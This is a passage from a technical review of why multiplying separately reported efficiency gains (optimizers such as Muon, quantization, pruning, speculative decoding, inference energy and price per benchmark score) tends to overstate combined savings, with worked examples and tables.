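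Comparing optimizers partway through a run can also give the wrong ranking, because their loss curves may cross several times as developers lower the learning rate towards the end. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour et al., 2023) had already reported such reversals in BERT and T5, two older types of language model. It tested Sophia and other training shortcuts, such as starting with a shallow network and adding layers later, and found that a well-tuned AdamW remained competitive.

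### Multiplying inflated savings

Suppose three papers each report a 1.4x compute saving from a different technique, all measured against the same poorly tuned baseline, but the true saving from each is 1.1x. Multiplying the published figures gives 1.4³, or 2.7x. If the true savings multiply, a developer whose baseline is already tuned gets 1.1³, or 1.3x.

A developer who starts from the poor settings also gains 1.4/1.1, or 1.27x, from tuning them. This gain comes only once, so the total is 1.27 × 1.33 = 1.7x. The 2.7x figure includes the tuning gain three times. With ten such techniques, the published figures would multiply to 29x and the true ones to 2.6x.

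### Does the saving shrink as models grow?

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the savings shrink as models grow. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and Muon, SOAP and Shampoo each saved about 1.4x over a well-tuned AdamW at every size. They tuned thoroughly only at the smallest size, then used theory and smaller tests to rescale the learning rate and weight decay for wider networks. When they kept the settings constant instead, the savings fell quickly with size. With a scaling rule that suits AdamW, Muon's saving at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1x.

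This may explain the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. As their models grew, they adjusted four settings for AdamW (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size) but only the learning rate for Muon, because Muon's other settings had looked stable in smaller tests. If Muon's best weight decay falls as networks get wider, as Qiu and colleagues found, the largest Muon models were undertuned, which could have hidden some of Muon's real saving.

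Small errors in loss are enough to cause such disagreements, since Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. Other measurements don't resolve the disagreement. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a saving of 1.11x to 1.18x. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a saving of 1.55x and finds nearly the same exponent for both optimizers, so it shows no sign of a decline. Its interval of 1.49x to 1.63x comes from resampling the training runs, so it doesn't cover errors in tuning.

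### Muon in large models

Several developers have used Muon for much larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Xin adds Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. This is good evidence that Muon works at scale, but calculating a saving factor would require a matching AdamW run.

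NVIDIA has published such matching runs. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with Muon and with AdamW, on 3 trillion tokens in batches of 25 million. Muon reached a lower loss. The Muon model scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro and 82.5% on mathematics, compared with 54.5% and 79.7% for the AdamW model, and their coding averages were equal. At 72 billion parameters, Muon again reached a lower loss, even though its run used twice the batch size. That Muon model scored 4.5 points higher than the AdamW model on coding and about 3 points lower on mathematics.

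Khona and colleagues didn't convert these results into a compute saving. They also didn't tune the two optimizers separately, but set Muon's learning rate so that its updates were as large as AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for scaling Muon to wider networks. The comparison is still strong evidence against the prediction that Muon loses its advantage at 7 billion parameters, although that prediction was for ordinary dense models and much smaller batches.

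Large developers may like Muon mainly because it handles large batches well, which lets them spread each step over more chips and finish sooner. In NVIDIA's tests, AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and an improved SOAP remained stable at up to 100 million tokens. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only about 0.13 million tokens, so they expect their 1.4x to be a lower bound.

Even with full tuning, no optimizer is best at every batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimizers at each batch size on a small speedrun model. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch but third at 2 million, where Shampoo was best. A saving measured at one batch size therefore may not hold at another.

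The ranking can also depend on whether researchers count data or time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings for each optimizer on small models. Muon had the lower loss after the same amount of data in every test. But with the standard single-chip code, Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW's. On the two language models, AdamW was therefore ahead by 3–7% in average loss over the same training time. On two image models, Muon's advantage outweighed its slower steps. Larger models and better code reduce Muon's overhead, so the language result probably doesn't apply to the large runs above.

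Poor tuning also hurt Muon more than AdamW. If a developer could try only one of the 23 settings, chosen at random, the average loss over the run would be 13.7% worse than the best for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With ten tries, both figures fall below 1%.

### How much Adam saves over SGD

Adam, from which AdamW derives, itself saves compute compared with SGD, an older baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at less than 2x.

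Adam's gain over SGD depends on the batch size. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. SGD matched Adam with 64 short passages per batch but did much worse with 1,024. In a longer test with a billion-parameter model and about 16,000 tokens per batch, SGD did slightly better than Adam.

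For a fixed amount of text, larger batches mean fewer steps. They also make the gradient less noisy, which lets Adam make more progress per step. Early in training, SGD makes about the same progress per step at any batch size, so it falls behind Adam when there are fewer steps.

Adam's saving in FLOPs can therefore disappear if a developer uses tiny batches, but Adam still saves time. Training on Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 16,000 tokens would take more than 900 million steps, or about three years at ten steps a second.

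SGD beat Adam narrowly, but Adam might have won with better tuning. Srećković and colleagues used 0.95 at every batch size for the Adam setting that controls how long the sizes of past gradients affect its updates. In Dang and colleagues' language-model tests, the best rule changed that setting with the batch size.

### How much tuning was left

The speedrun has a separate track for optimizers, in which the model and data are fixed and the score is the number of steps needed to reach the target loss. Prime Intellect let two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on this track for two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 H200 hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990.

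The track improved by 1.19x in total from the agents' first target of 3,500 steps, on top of the gain from Muon itself. That is about as large as some estimates of Muon's whole advantage over AdamW. Human contributors deserve part of the credit, because the agents borrowed several of their new Muon variants. The agents' own gains came from searching over settings and combining existing methods. When Prime Intellect required the agents to come up with new ideas, none of those ideas improved the result. Removing parts of the best recipe saved about 20 steps, because some of them had been making it worse.

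The agents also often undertuned the new optimizer rather than the baseline, testing it without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped promising methods too early, including SOAP, which the final record uses for some of the weights.

A search of this size uses a lot of compute relative to what it saves. The runs took about 1.4 chip-hours each on average, so if 2% fewer steps means 2% less time, the search would save as much compute as it used only after about 500,000 more runs. It is worthwhile only if the settings carry over to much larger models. Xin tested this for weight decay on a small scale, and the settings predicted from the two smallest models were 1.3 to 1.5 times the best values for the third.

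## Quantization, pruning and speculative decoding on one model

Better optimizers save compute only during training. Quantization, pruning and speculative decoding are common ways to make a finished model more efficient to run. Multiplying their separate savings usually overstates the total, because quantization and speculative decoding relieve the same bottleneck, and quantization and pruning both add errors to the model.

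### Memory traffic as the bottleneck

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the chip reads 140 GB per token, as *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) points out. Each weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs one FLOP per byte it reads. An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 295 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, according to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025), so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

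When the model reads a prompt, the limit is usually arithmetic instead, because it processes all the prompt's tokens at once and uses each weight many times per read from memory. Serving many users together also lets them share each read of the weights. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the chip still has to read each user's key-value cache, the stored results from earlier tokens, separately.

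| Technique | Storage | Memory traffic per token | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizing the weights | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Quantizing weights and intermediate values | Falls | Falls | Faster on chips with low-precision units |
| Pruning | Falls, minus the space for recording positions | Falls if the chip reads the compact form | Falls if the chip can skip zeros |
| Speculative decoding | Rises slightly | Falls | Rises |

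In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. This pass reads the weights only once, so it can take little longer than generating a single token. If the full model gives a guessed token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the full model accepts the guess with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution, so every round produces at least one token. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that the finished text follows exactly the same distribution as text from the full model alone, however poor the draft.

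### Speculative decoding on 4-bit models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, tested whether the two savings multiply. They used EAGLE-2, a speculative method whose draft model has a single Transformer layer. It proposes a branching tree of possible continuations rather than one sequence. They applied it to versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, quantized in several ways. Rearranged, their formula for the speedup from speculation is:

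speedup = τ / (d·T_d/T_t + T_v(n)/T_t)

τ is the average number of tokens gained per round. T_t is the time the full model takes to write one token the ordinary way. The draft model makes d passes of T_d each, and the full model then takes T_v(n) to check n drafted tokens. The denominator is therefore the cost of one round, measured in ordinary steps.

Quantization hardly changes τ, but it raises both terms in the denominator. Drafting becomes relatively more expensive because T_t falls and T_d doesn't. Zhang and colleagues kept the draft model at 16 bits, since earlier work had found that quantizing it leads to many more rejections. (This would only affect speed. As *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) notes, compressing the draft model can't change the final output.)

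Checking also becomes slower relative to an ordinary step. With the 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100, checking 60 drafted tokens took less than 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step with 16-bit or 8-bit weights, but 1.8 times as long with 4-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate values.

Speculative decoding relies on idle arithmetic units, and quantization leaves fewer of them idle. In a rough calculation, checking 60 tokens at 16 bits takes 60 FLOPs per byte of weights. At 4 bits, each byte holds two weights, so the same check takes 240 FLOPs per byte. By NVIDIA's specifications, an A100 can perform about 150 FLOPs of 16-bit arithmetic per byte it reads. The 16-bit check is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, while the 4-bit check is limited by arithmetic and should take about 240/150 = 1.6 times as long as an ordinary 4-bit decoding step.

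The following illustrative case uses these checking costs with round numbers for everything else. Quantization alone gives a 2.5x speedup.

| | 16-bit model | 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens gained per round | 4 | 4 |
| Drafting cost, in ordinary steps | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Checking cost, in ordinary steps | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Speedup from speculation | 4/1.5 = 2.67x | 4/2.55 = 1.57x |
| Total speedup over the plain 16-bit model | 2.67x | 2.5 × 1.57 = 3.9x |

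The combined speedup is less than the 2.5 × 2.67 = 6.7x that comes from multiplying the two separate speedups. Quantization only reduces checking from the equivalent of 1.2 steps of the original 16-bit model to 0.72, and drafting still takes 0.3. As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't get faster limits the total speedup.

The measurements for the 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters show the same effect. Larger draft trees gained more tokens per round but soon made generation slower. The last column is the tokens gained divided by the speedup.

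| Draft passes | Tokens in the tree | Tokens gained per round | Speedup over the plain 4-bit model | Implied cost of a round, in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 3.25 | 2.10x | 1.55 |
| 4 | 32 | 3.57 | 2.12x | 1.68 |
| 5 | 40 | 3.73 | 1.86x | 2.01 |
| 6 | 48 | 3.81 | 1.80x | 2.12 |

Going from three draft passes to six produced 17% more tokens per round, but each round took 37% longer. A developer who tuned the tree on a 16-bit model and then quantized the model would therefore have a tree that is too large. *SMART* (2026) avoids this by choosing the tree that gives the most tokens per unit of total time, rather than the most accepted tokens.

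### Other hardware and a different way of drafting

Which technique saves more depends on the chip. On the A100, EAGLE-2 alone sped up the 16-bit 8-billion-parameter model more than 4-bit quantization alone did. On the RTX 3090, a consumer card, quantization gave the larger speedup, and adding EAGLE-2 to the 4-bit model on that card gave no further speedup.

Depending on the software, speculative decoding can also slow generation down. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.61x on consumer hardware for a 3-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model. But speculative decoding slowed down one quantized implementation, which checked small groups of tokens one after another instead of together.

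Zhang and colleagues also redesigned the drafting. They first used a 4-bit Llama with 8 billion parameters to draft a single sequence of six or seven tokens. Drafting took almost twice as long as with EAGLE-2, but a short sequence is quick to check, so the speedup for the 70-billion-parameter model was 2.31x, compared with EAGLE-2's best of 2.12x. They then used EAGLE-2 to draft trees for the 8-billion-parameter model, which checks them and passes a short sequence to the 70-billion-parameter model. This combination raised the speedup to 2.78x.

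The 2.78x is relative to the 4-bit model without speculation. The 16-bit version needs 140 GB, which exceeds the A100's 80 GB, so the joint saving over 16 bits on this card is unknown. The redesign needs about 76 milliseconds to prepare its draft models before the first token, compared with 6 for EAGLE-2 alone. At the measured speeds, it makes up the extra time after about 22 tokens.

Most of the advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with EAGLE-3, a newer draft model. Across six kinds of task, the speedup averaged 2.77x for EAGLE-3 alone and 2.84x for the redesign. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the redesign, because its middle model came from a different Llama release than the large model and so predicted that model's output less well.

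These speedups don't quite preserve performance either, because 4-bit weights change the model's output, although speculation doesn't. With the better of two methods that quantize only the weights to 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 61.6% to 57.9%, and the larger model's fell from 78.7% to 76.2%.

Huang and Wen (2026) quantized only to 8 bits in *Quasar*, which should avoid most of the conflict. Their draft method adds almost no overhead because it copies phrases that have already appeared in the text. On Qwen3-8B, speculation with a 16-bit checker gave a 1.18x speedup over the plain 16-bit model. Switching to an 8-bit checker raised this to 1.28x, a further gain of only about 1.08x, even though 8-bit weights halve the weight traffic. About 1.05x of that gain came from a rise in tokens gained per round, from 1.33 to 1.40, so each round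 became only about 3% faster. The method, which Huang and Wen call lossless, preserves the output distribution of the 8-bit checker, not that of the 16-bit model.

### How pruning and quantization errors compound

Combining pruning with quantization raises a different problem, because both change the model's answers. Harma and colleagues analysed a common kind of pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and a common kind of quantization, which rounds each block of weights to a grid scaled to the block's largest weight. In the 2:4 pruning pattern, at most two of every four weights remain.

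Suppose a hypothetical block has the weights 1.00, 0.74, 0.26 and 0, and quantization rounds weights to a grid with steps of 0.5. Pruning alone deletes the 0.26, for a total error of 0.26. Rounding alone turns both 0.74 and 0.26 into 0.5, for a total error of 0.48. If the developer prunes first and then rounds, the error is 0.26 + 0.24 = 0.50, less than the sum of the separate errors, 0.74. If the developer rounds first, the two middle weights both become 0.5, and pruning may delete the one that was originally 0.74. In that case the error is 0.74 + 0.24 = 0.98.

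Harma and colleagues proved that rounding weights before pruning them can produce an error larger than the sum of the two separate errors, by up to twice the largest rounding error for each pruned weight. Pruning first avoids this excess because the largest weight always survives, so the rounding grid stays the same. In either order, errors can still compound once the model multiplies its weights by its inputs.

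Researchers added the increase in perplexity from each technique alone to the original model's perplexity, then compared the total with the measured result of combining the techniques. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 5.12, and 2:4 pruning alone raised it to 9.30.

| Number format, with 2:4 pruning | Expected if the increases add | Pruned first | Quantized first |
|---|---|---|---|
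| 8-bit integers | 9.37 | 9.37 | 14.65 |
| A 6-bit block format | 9.42 | 10.68 | 18.64 |

When the model was pruned first and then quantized to 8-bit numbers, the combined increase equaled the sum of the separate increases. The 6-bit format produced the 13% excess mentioned earlier. A few other combinations did slightly better than the sum. Harma and colleagues suggest using the sum as a quick estimate to narrow the search for good combinations.

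The gap between the two orders may not come entirely from the order, because the fine-tuning also differed. In the pruned-first tests, Harma and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned model at full precision and then quantized it. In the quantized-first tests, they fine-tuned the model while it was both quantized and pruned. In this model, 2:4 pruning alone does far more damage than the interaction between pruning and quantization, and a developer with a strict performance target couldn't use 2:4 pruning at all.

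Compression techniques may combine more simply if the developer trains the model in compressed form from the start. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) assigns each format a "capacity", which predicts how well models trained in it will perform. Apart from pathological cases, the capacity of a 4-bit, 2:4-pruned model is the product of the capacities for 4-bit and 2:4 alone. The combined loss of performance is therefore predictable, but the developer still has to make up for it with a larger model or more training.

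### Which technique to apply first

In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that pruning should always come first. They object that Harma and colleagues studied only simple methods, and propose first applying whichever technique does less damage. They tested this rule with several methods on language and image models. With 5% of individual weights pruned, the order changed perplexity by less than 0.02 when the model was quantized to 5 to 9 bits. At 4 bits, where quantization does much more damage, perplexity was 49.9 higher with quantizing first than with pruning first. When they removed whole sublayers instead, it was 9.4 higher at 4 bits with quantizing first.

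*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) got better results with the reverse order, quantizing before pruning. With six layers removed from Llama 2, perplexity was 18.58 when quantization came first and 19.77 when pruning came first. This fits the rule if removing whole layers does more damage than 4-bit quantization.

The results of Harma and colleagues fit the rule less well. In their tests, 8-bit quantization raised perplexity by less than 0.1 and 2:4 pruning raised it by about 4, so under the rule quantizing first should have worked better, but it was much worse than pruning first. Fine-tuning could explain this, since Kim and colleagues list heavy retraining as a case where their rule can fail. The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for compressing a model without retraining it, but developers still need to test both orders.

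Some techniques that help quantization damage pruning. Many recent quantization methods first "rotate" the weights, which spreads out extreme values so that rounding does less harm. When Kim and colleagues pruned 40% of the weights in Llama 3 8B, perplexity rose from 6.1 to 8.5 without rotation and to 98.2 with it. Rotation made the result worse because spreading out the values changes which weights look unimportant. At 10% pruning, the two perplexities differed by only 0.05, so multiplying savings measured at mild settings would not reveal this failure.

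Two studies of image classifiers found that pruning last gives worse results. *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (Zhou and Shen, 2026) combined pruning and 8-bit quantization with distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger or more accurate one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, its ResNet-18 scored 79.6% when pruning came first and 76.6% when it came last. The uncompressed network scored only 78.4%, which suggests that it was poorly trained and makes compression without loss look easier than it is.

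The other study reports a much larger effect. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Order of Compression*, added early exit, in which the network stops at an intermediate layer if the prediction there is confident enough. With at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy lost, the best order of the four techniques reduced ResNet34's computation by 858x on CIFAR-10, compared with 155x for an order with pruning last. On ImageNet, a harder task, the best order gave only a 38x reduction. All these figures count operations on single bits, and few chips would run faster by the same factor.

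### Why a storage ratio is not a speedup

*Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015), the best-known example of multiplied compression, reduced AlexNet's file size in three steps without losing accuracy.

| After | Size | Total ratio | Ratio for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 MB | 1x | |
| Pruning | 27 MB | 9x | 9x |
| Quantization | 8.9 MB | 27x | 3.0x |
| Huffman coding | 6.9 MB | 35x | 1.3x |

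The steps multiply exactly to 35x because each starts from the previous result, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, but the separate savings don't multiply. Quantization reduced the remaining weights from 32 bits to an average of 5.4, a factor of 5.9. Multiplying that by the 9x from pruning would give 53x. The measured ratio after both steps was only 27x, mainly because a pruned file must also store the positions of the remaining weights. These positions take about 4 bits per weight, which the 9x for pruning leaves out. Huffman coding then gives the most common values shorter codes.

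Han and colleagues found no sign that pruning made quantization harder. Accuracy started to fall at the same number of bits whether or not they had pruned the network. This doesn't contradict Harma and colleagues, who note that older image networks, like the ones Han and colleagues tested, tolerate rounding better than language models do. Han and colleagues also rounded only the weights, not the inputs.

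The network's speedup was smaller than its 35x reduction in size. Han and colleagues timed only the pruned layers, because standard software couldn't run their quantized format. In AlexNet's largest layer, pruning removed 91% of the weights. This cut the layer's time for a single image on an NVIDIA Titan X from 542 microseconds to 135, a 4.0x speedup. In batches of 64, however, pruning raised the time per image from 20 microseconds to 95, making the layer almost five times slower. Batching lets the full layer reuse each weight it reads, which removes most of the benefit of reading fewer weights, and the pruned layer still has to look up scattered positions.

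Zhou and Shen found much the same on an ordinary processor. Pruning half the weights of ResNet-18 shrank the file from 43 MB to 27 MB but raised the running time from 2.45 to 2.55 milliseconds. Quantizing to 8 bits made the network 2.5x faster. Combining the two made the file 6.3x smaller, but the speedup was still only 2.5x.

Pruning works better when the chip supports the pattern directly, as recent NVIDIA chips do for 2:4. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) reports that adding 2:4 pruning to 8-bit quantization made the main layers of a Llama model 1.3x to 1.7x faster at processing prompts. On Blackwell, the newest NVIDIA generation tested, adding it to a 4-bit format gave a 1.4x speedup, for a total of nearly 5x over 16 bits. The savings from quantization and pruning combine here, although halving the arithmetic would ideally give 2x. The gain for the whole model is smaller, because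 attention and some other parts don't shrink.

Decompressing weights can also take longer than reading them uncompressed. DFloat11, a lossless compression format for weights, runs 4.8x to 6.7x slower on an H100 than NVIDIA's standard library for uncompressed weights, according to *SpecPilot* (2026). *LazyWeights* (2026) found that arithmetic rather than memory traffic limited speed on one small edge device, so reading fewer bytes saved little time. Decoding Huffman-coded weights in software took 54–69% of the time per token.

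A model's file size matters most when the model doesn't fit in memory. The chip then has to fetch some of the weights from much slower storage for every token, and *LazyWeights* reports that this became the main limit for a 7-billion-parameter model on the same device. Compressing a model just enough to fit can therefore speed it up by more than the storage ratio, while further compression may add little speed. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 35 GB and runs on a single A100, which couldn't hold it at 16 bits.

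## Serving language models: energy per prompt and price per benchmark score

The tests of quantization, pruning and speculative decoding covered a few models on a few chips. Google measured the combined effect of its changes across a whole service, its Gemini assistant, and found that the median text prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. A Microsoft team projects further savings of 8x to 20x for large models, but those totals come from multiplying assumed factors. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen, by roughly 5x to 13x a year in recent estimates, and better algorithms explain only part of that drop.

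### Google's measured total

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, estimated that the median prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. They measured power at the machines' power supplies and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, and the processors and memory that support them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for spikes in demand added about 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads added about another 0.02 Wh. The estimate excludes training.

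Google attributes the 33x fall in energy to better models (23x) and fuller use of its machines (1.4x), which multiply to 32x because the factors are rounded. Emissions per kilowatt-hour, after credit for the clean energy Google buys, also fell 1.4x, from 135 grams to 94, so emissions from electricity fell 47x. The 2024 values in this table are calculated from the published reductions.

| Per median prompt | May 2024 | May 2025 | Reduction |
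|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 7.9 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 33x |
| Emissions from electricity | 1.08 g | 0.023 g | 47x |
| Other emissions, mainly from making the hardware | 0.36 g | 0.010 g | 36x |
| Total emissions | 1.44 g | 0.033 g | 44x |

The 44x reduction is for the two kinds of emissions added together, so it lies between their separate reductions of 36x and 47x. The factors that make up the 47x can be multiplied without assuming they are independent, because they break down a total reduction that Google measured.

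The contribution of each step is less certain. Elsworth and colleagues don't explain how they separated the 23x from the 1.4x, and they note that smaller models let Google process more prompts at once, which itself improves utilization. They give no separate factor for newer chips, so any gain from those must be inside the 23x. The electricity factor depends on whether clean-energy purchases are credited. Without that credit, emissions per kilowatt-hour fell only from 366 grams to 345, and the 47x would be about 35x.

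### What the median prompt leaves open

Google's published median is the average energy per prompt of one of the models behind Gemini, not the energy of one typical prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and chose the one that handled the prompt at the halfway point. They used this method because a small share of prompts uses a lot of energy and would dominate an ordinary average.

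However, the median energy per prompt can jump when traffic moves between models. Suppose a service has a small model that uses 0.25 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 8 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the median falls from 8 Wh to 0.25 Wh, a 32x reduction, but total energy falls by only about 4%. Google's median may have fallen much more gradually than in this example, but the published figures don't show how much of the fall came from such shifts.

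Google also didn't hold prompt difficulty or answer quality constant, so the 33x isn't strictly a saving factor. The saving at equal quality is larger than 33x if the newer models answer better, and smaller if Google moved ordinary prompts to a less capable model.

Comparisons between companies are even riskier, because researchers include different things in their measurements. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, their estimate fell from 0.24 Wh to 0.10 Wh. Comparing the full 2024 figure with this narrow 2025 one would give a 79x saving instead of 33x.

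### Microsoft's projected total

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated energy from public performance data instead of metering a service. Their formula is:

energy per query = overhead × P × L / (3.6 × T × α)

P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and T is the number of tokens the server produces per second. Overhead covers cooling and power conversion, and dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The factor α is the assumed gain from an improvement and equals 1 for current systems.

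The team drew 10,000 random combinations of these values for open models with more than 200 billion parameters, with a median answer of 300 tokens. The median energy was 0.31 Wh, and half the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They then repeated the simulation with one category of improvement at a time, taking the range for α from published results. The last two columns show the factors they multiplied to get their totals.

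| Improvement | Assumed range of α | Median energy | Saving at the median | Conservative case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and data centres | 1.5x–2.5x | 0.16 Wh | 1.9x | 1.5x | 2x |
| Serving software and routing | 1.5x–5x | 0.11 Wh | 2.8x | 2x | 2.5x |
| Models | 1.5x–10x | 0.08 Wh | 3.9x | 2.5x | 4x |
| Product | 3.4x–125x | | 21x | about 8x | 20x |

Each of the three lower energy figures is 0.31 Wh divided by the midpoint of the assumed range on a log scale, so these figures are not new evidence for the savings. The "optimistic" 20x is close to the product of the three midpoints, so it is optimistic only if the improvements overlap.

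The 8x and 20x figures both depend on each category saving the same proportion of energy after a developer has adopted the other two. Oviedo and colleagues leave lower-precision arithmetic out of the hardware range because they count it under models. They also warn that multiplying the upper ends of the ranges would overstate the total because the savings overlap. But overlap would also make the product of moderate values too high.

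The savings from the model and serving categories probably overlap to some extent. The model category includes quantization, and the serving category includes speculative decoding, which gave little or no extra speed on some 4-bit models. The simulated servers are also fully loaded, so speculative decoding has fewer idle arithmetic units to use.

Routing sends easy queries to a small model, so its savings overlap with those from making the large model more efficient. In a hypothetical service, a small model uses a tenth of the large model's energy and can handle 75% of queries. Routing alone cuts energy to 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of the original, a saving of 3.1x. Replacing the large model with an equally good one that uses a fifth of the energy saves 5x without routing. Multiplying the two savings gives 15x, but using both techniques cuts energy to 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125 of the original, a saving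 of only 8x.

Oviedo and colleagues say their totals are consistent with Google's 33x reduction, but this is weak support for their totals. Google started from an implied 7.9 Wh per prompt, about 25 times the 0.31 Wh baseline in their projection. That baseline already includes 8-bit arithmetic, batching and other standard methods, so a service that starts there has fewer easy savings left. The two estimates also aren't fully independent, because Oviedo and colleagues cite Google's paper for part of their range for models.

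The simulation also shows that total energy use can rise much more than the median. A long reasoning query, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens, takes 3.91 Wh, 13 times as much as an ordinary one. A billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours. If one query in ten were long, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, but the median query would use only slightly more energy. To forecast total energy, the team assumed savings of only 1.5x to 3x, which would bring the mixed workload back down to about 0.8 gigawatt-hours.

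### The price of a fixed score

Companies rarely publish their energy use, but they do publish their prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used these prices in *The Price of Progress* to estimate how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper. They multiplied each model's lowest available price per token, at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025, by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. A reasoning model that writes long answers can therefore be expensive even if its price per token is low.

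They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and fitted a formula to the rest:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(score/(1 − score)) − r × t

Here t is time in years, and e^r is the factor by which the price of a fixed score falls each year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they repeated the fit with only open models. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they estimated at 30% a year. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, this leaves 4.60 × 0.7 = 3.22x. The table shows 90% intervals in brackets.

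| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4x–11.5x) | 4.6x (2.2x–9.6x) | 3.2x (1.54x–6.75x) |
| Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7x (5.3x–25.9x) | 4.7x (1.9x–11.3x) | 3.3x (1.4x–7.9x) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 4.7x (0.7x–32x) | too few models | too few models |

The estimate of about 3x a year for algorithmic progress covers everything except hardware and profit margins, including better training data, distillation and mixture of experts. It is very uncertain, with a range of 1.54x to 6.75x a year, which compounds to between 3.7x and about 310x over three years.

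The hardware adjustment matters much less than this. With Epoch AI's more recent hardware estimate of 1.49x a year, the GPQA figure would be 3.1x.

The adjustment for competition is more doubtful. Restricting the fit to open models reduces the yearly price decline by a factor of 1.15 on GPQA Diamond but 2.5 on the mathematics test. A shrinking profit margin should lower the price of a token by the same amount regardless of the question, so the larger reduction on the mathematics test probably also reflects technical differences between open and closed models, or chance.

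The 3x figure also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues kept all the open models instead of only those that improved on earlier ones, the price of a fixed GPQA score fell by 1.2x a year, less than their estimate of the hardware gain alone. The 3x figure therefore describes what a buyer gains by always switching to the best offer, not how much a typical new model improves. Gundlach and colleagues support the figure with a separate measurement of a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency on constant hardware, but that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8x a year.

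The rate of price decline also depends strongly on the target score. For all models, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7 in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation or mixture of experts may help more at high scores. Prices for high scores also start at the launch price of a new frontier model, so they have more room to fall.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* already uses the 3.22x estimate in a forecast, combining it with rates from training to get about 2.5x a year. In its model, AI research can keep accelerating without more chips or staff only if efficiency grows faster than research staff have grown, about 2.4x a year. The interval around the 3.22x estimate, 1.54x to 6.75x, extends well above and below that threshold. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the forecast's uncertainty.

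### From 9x to 900x a year

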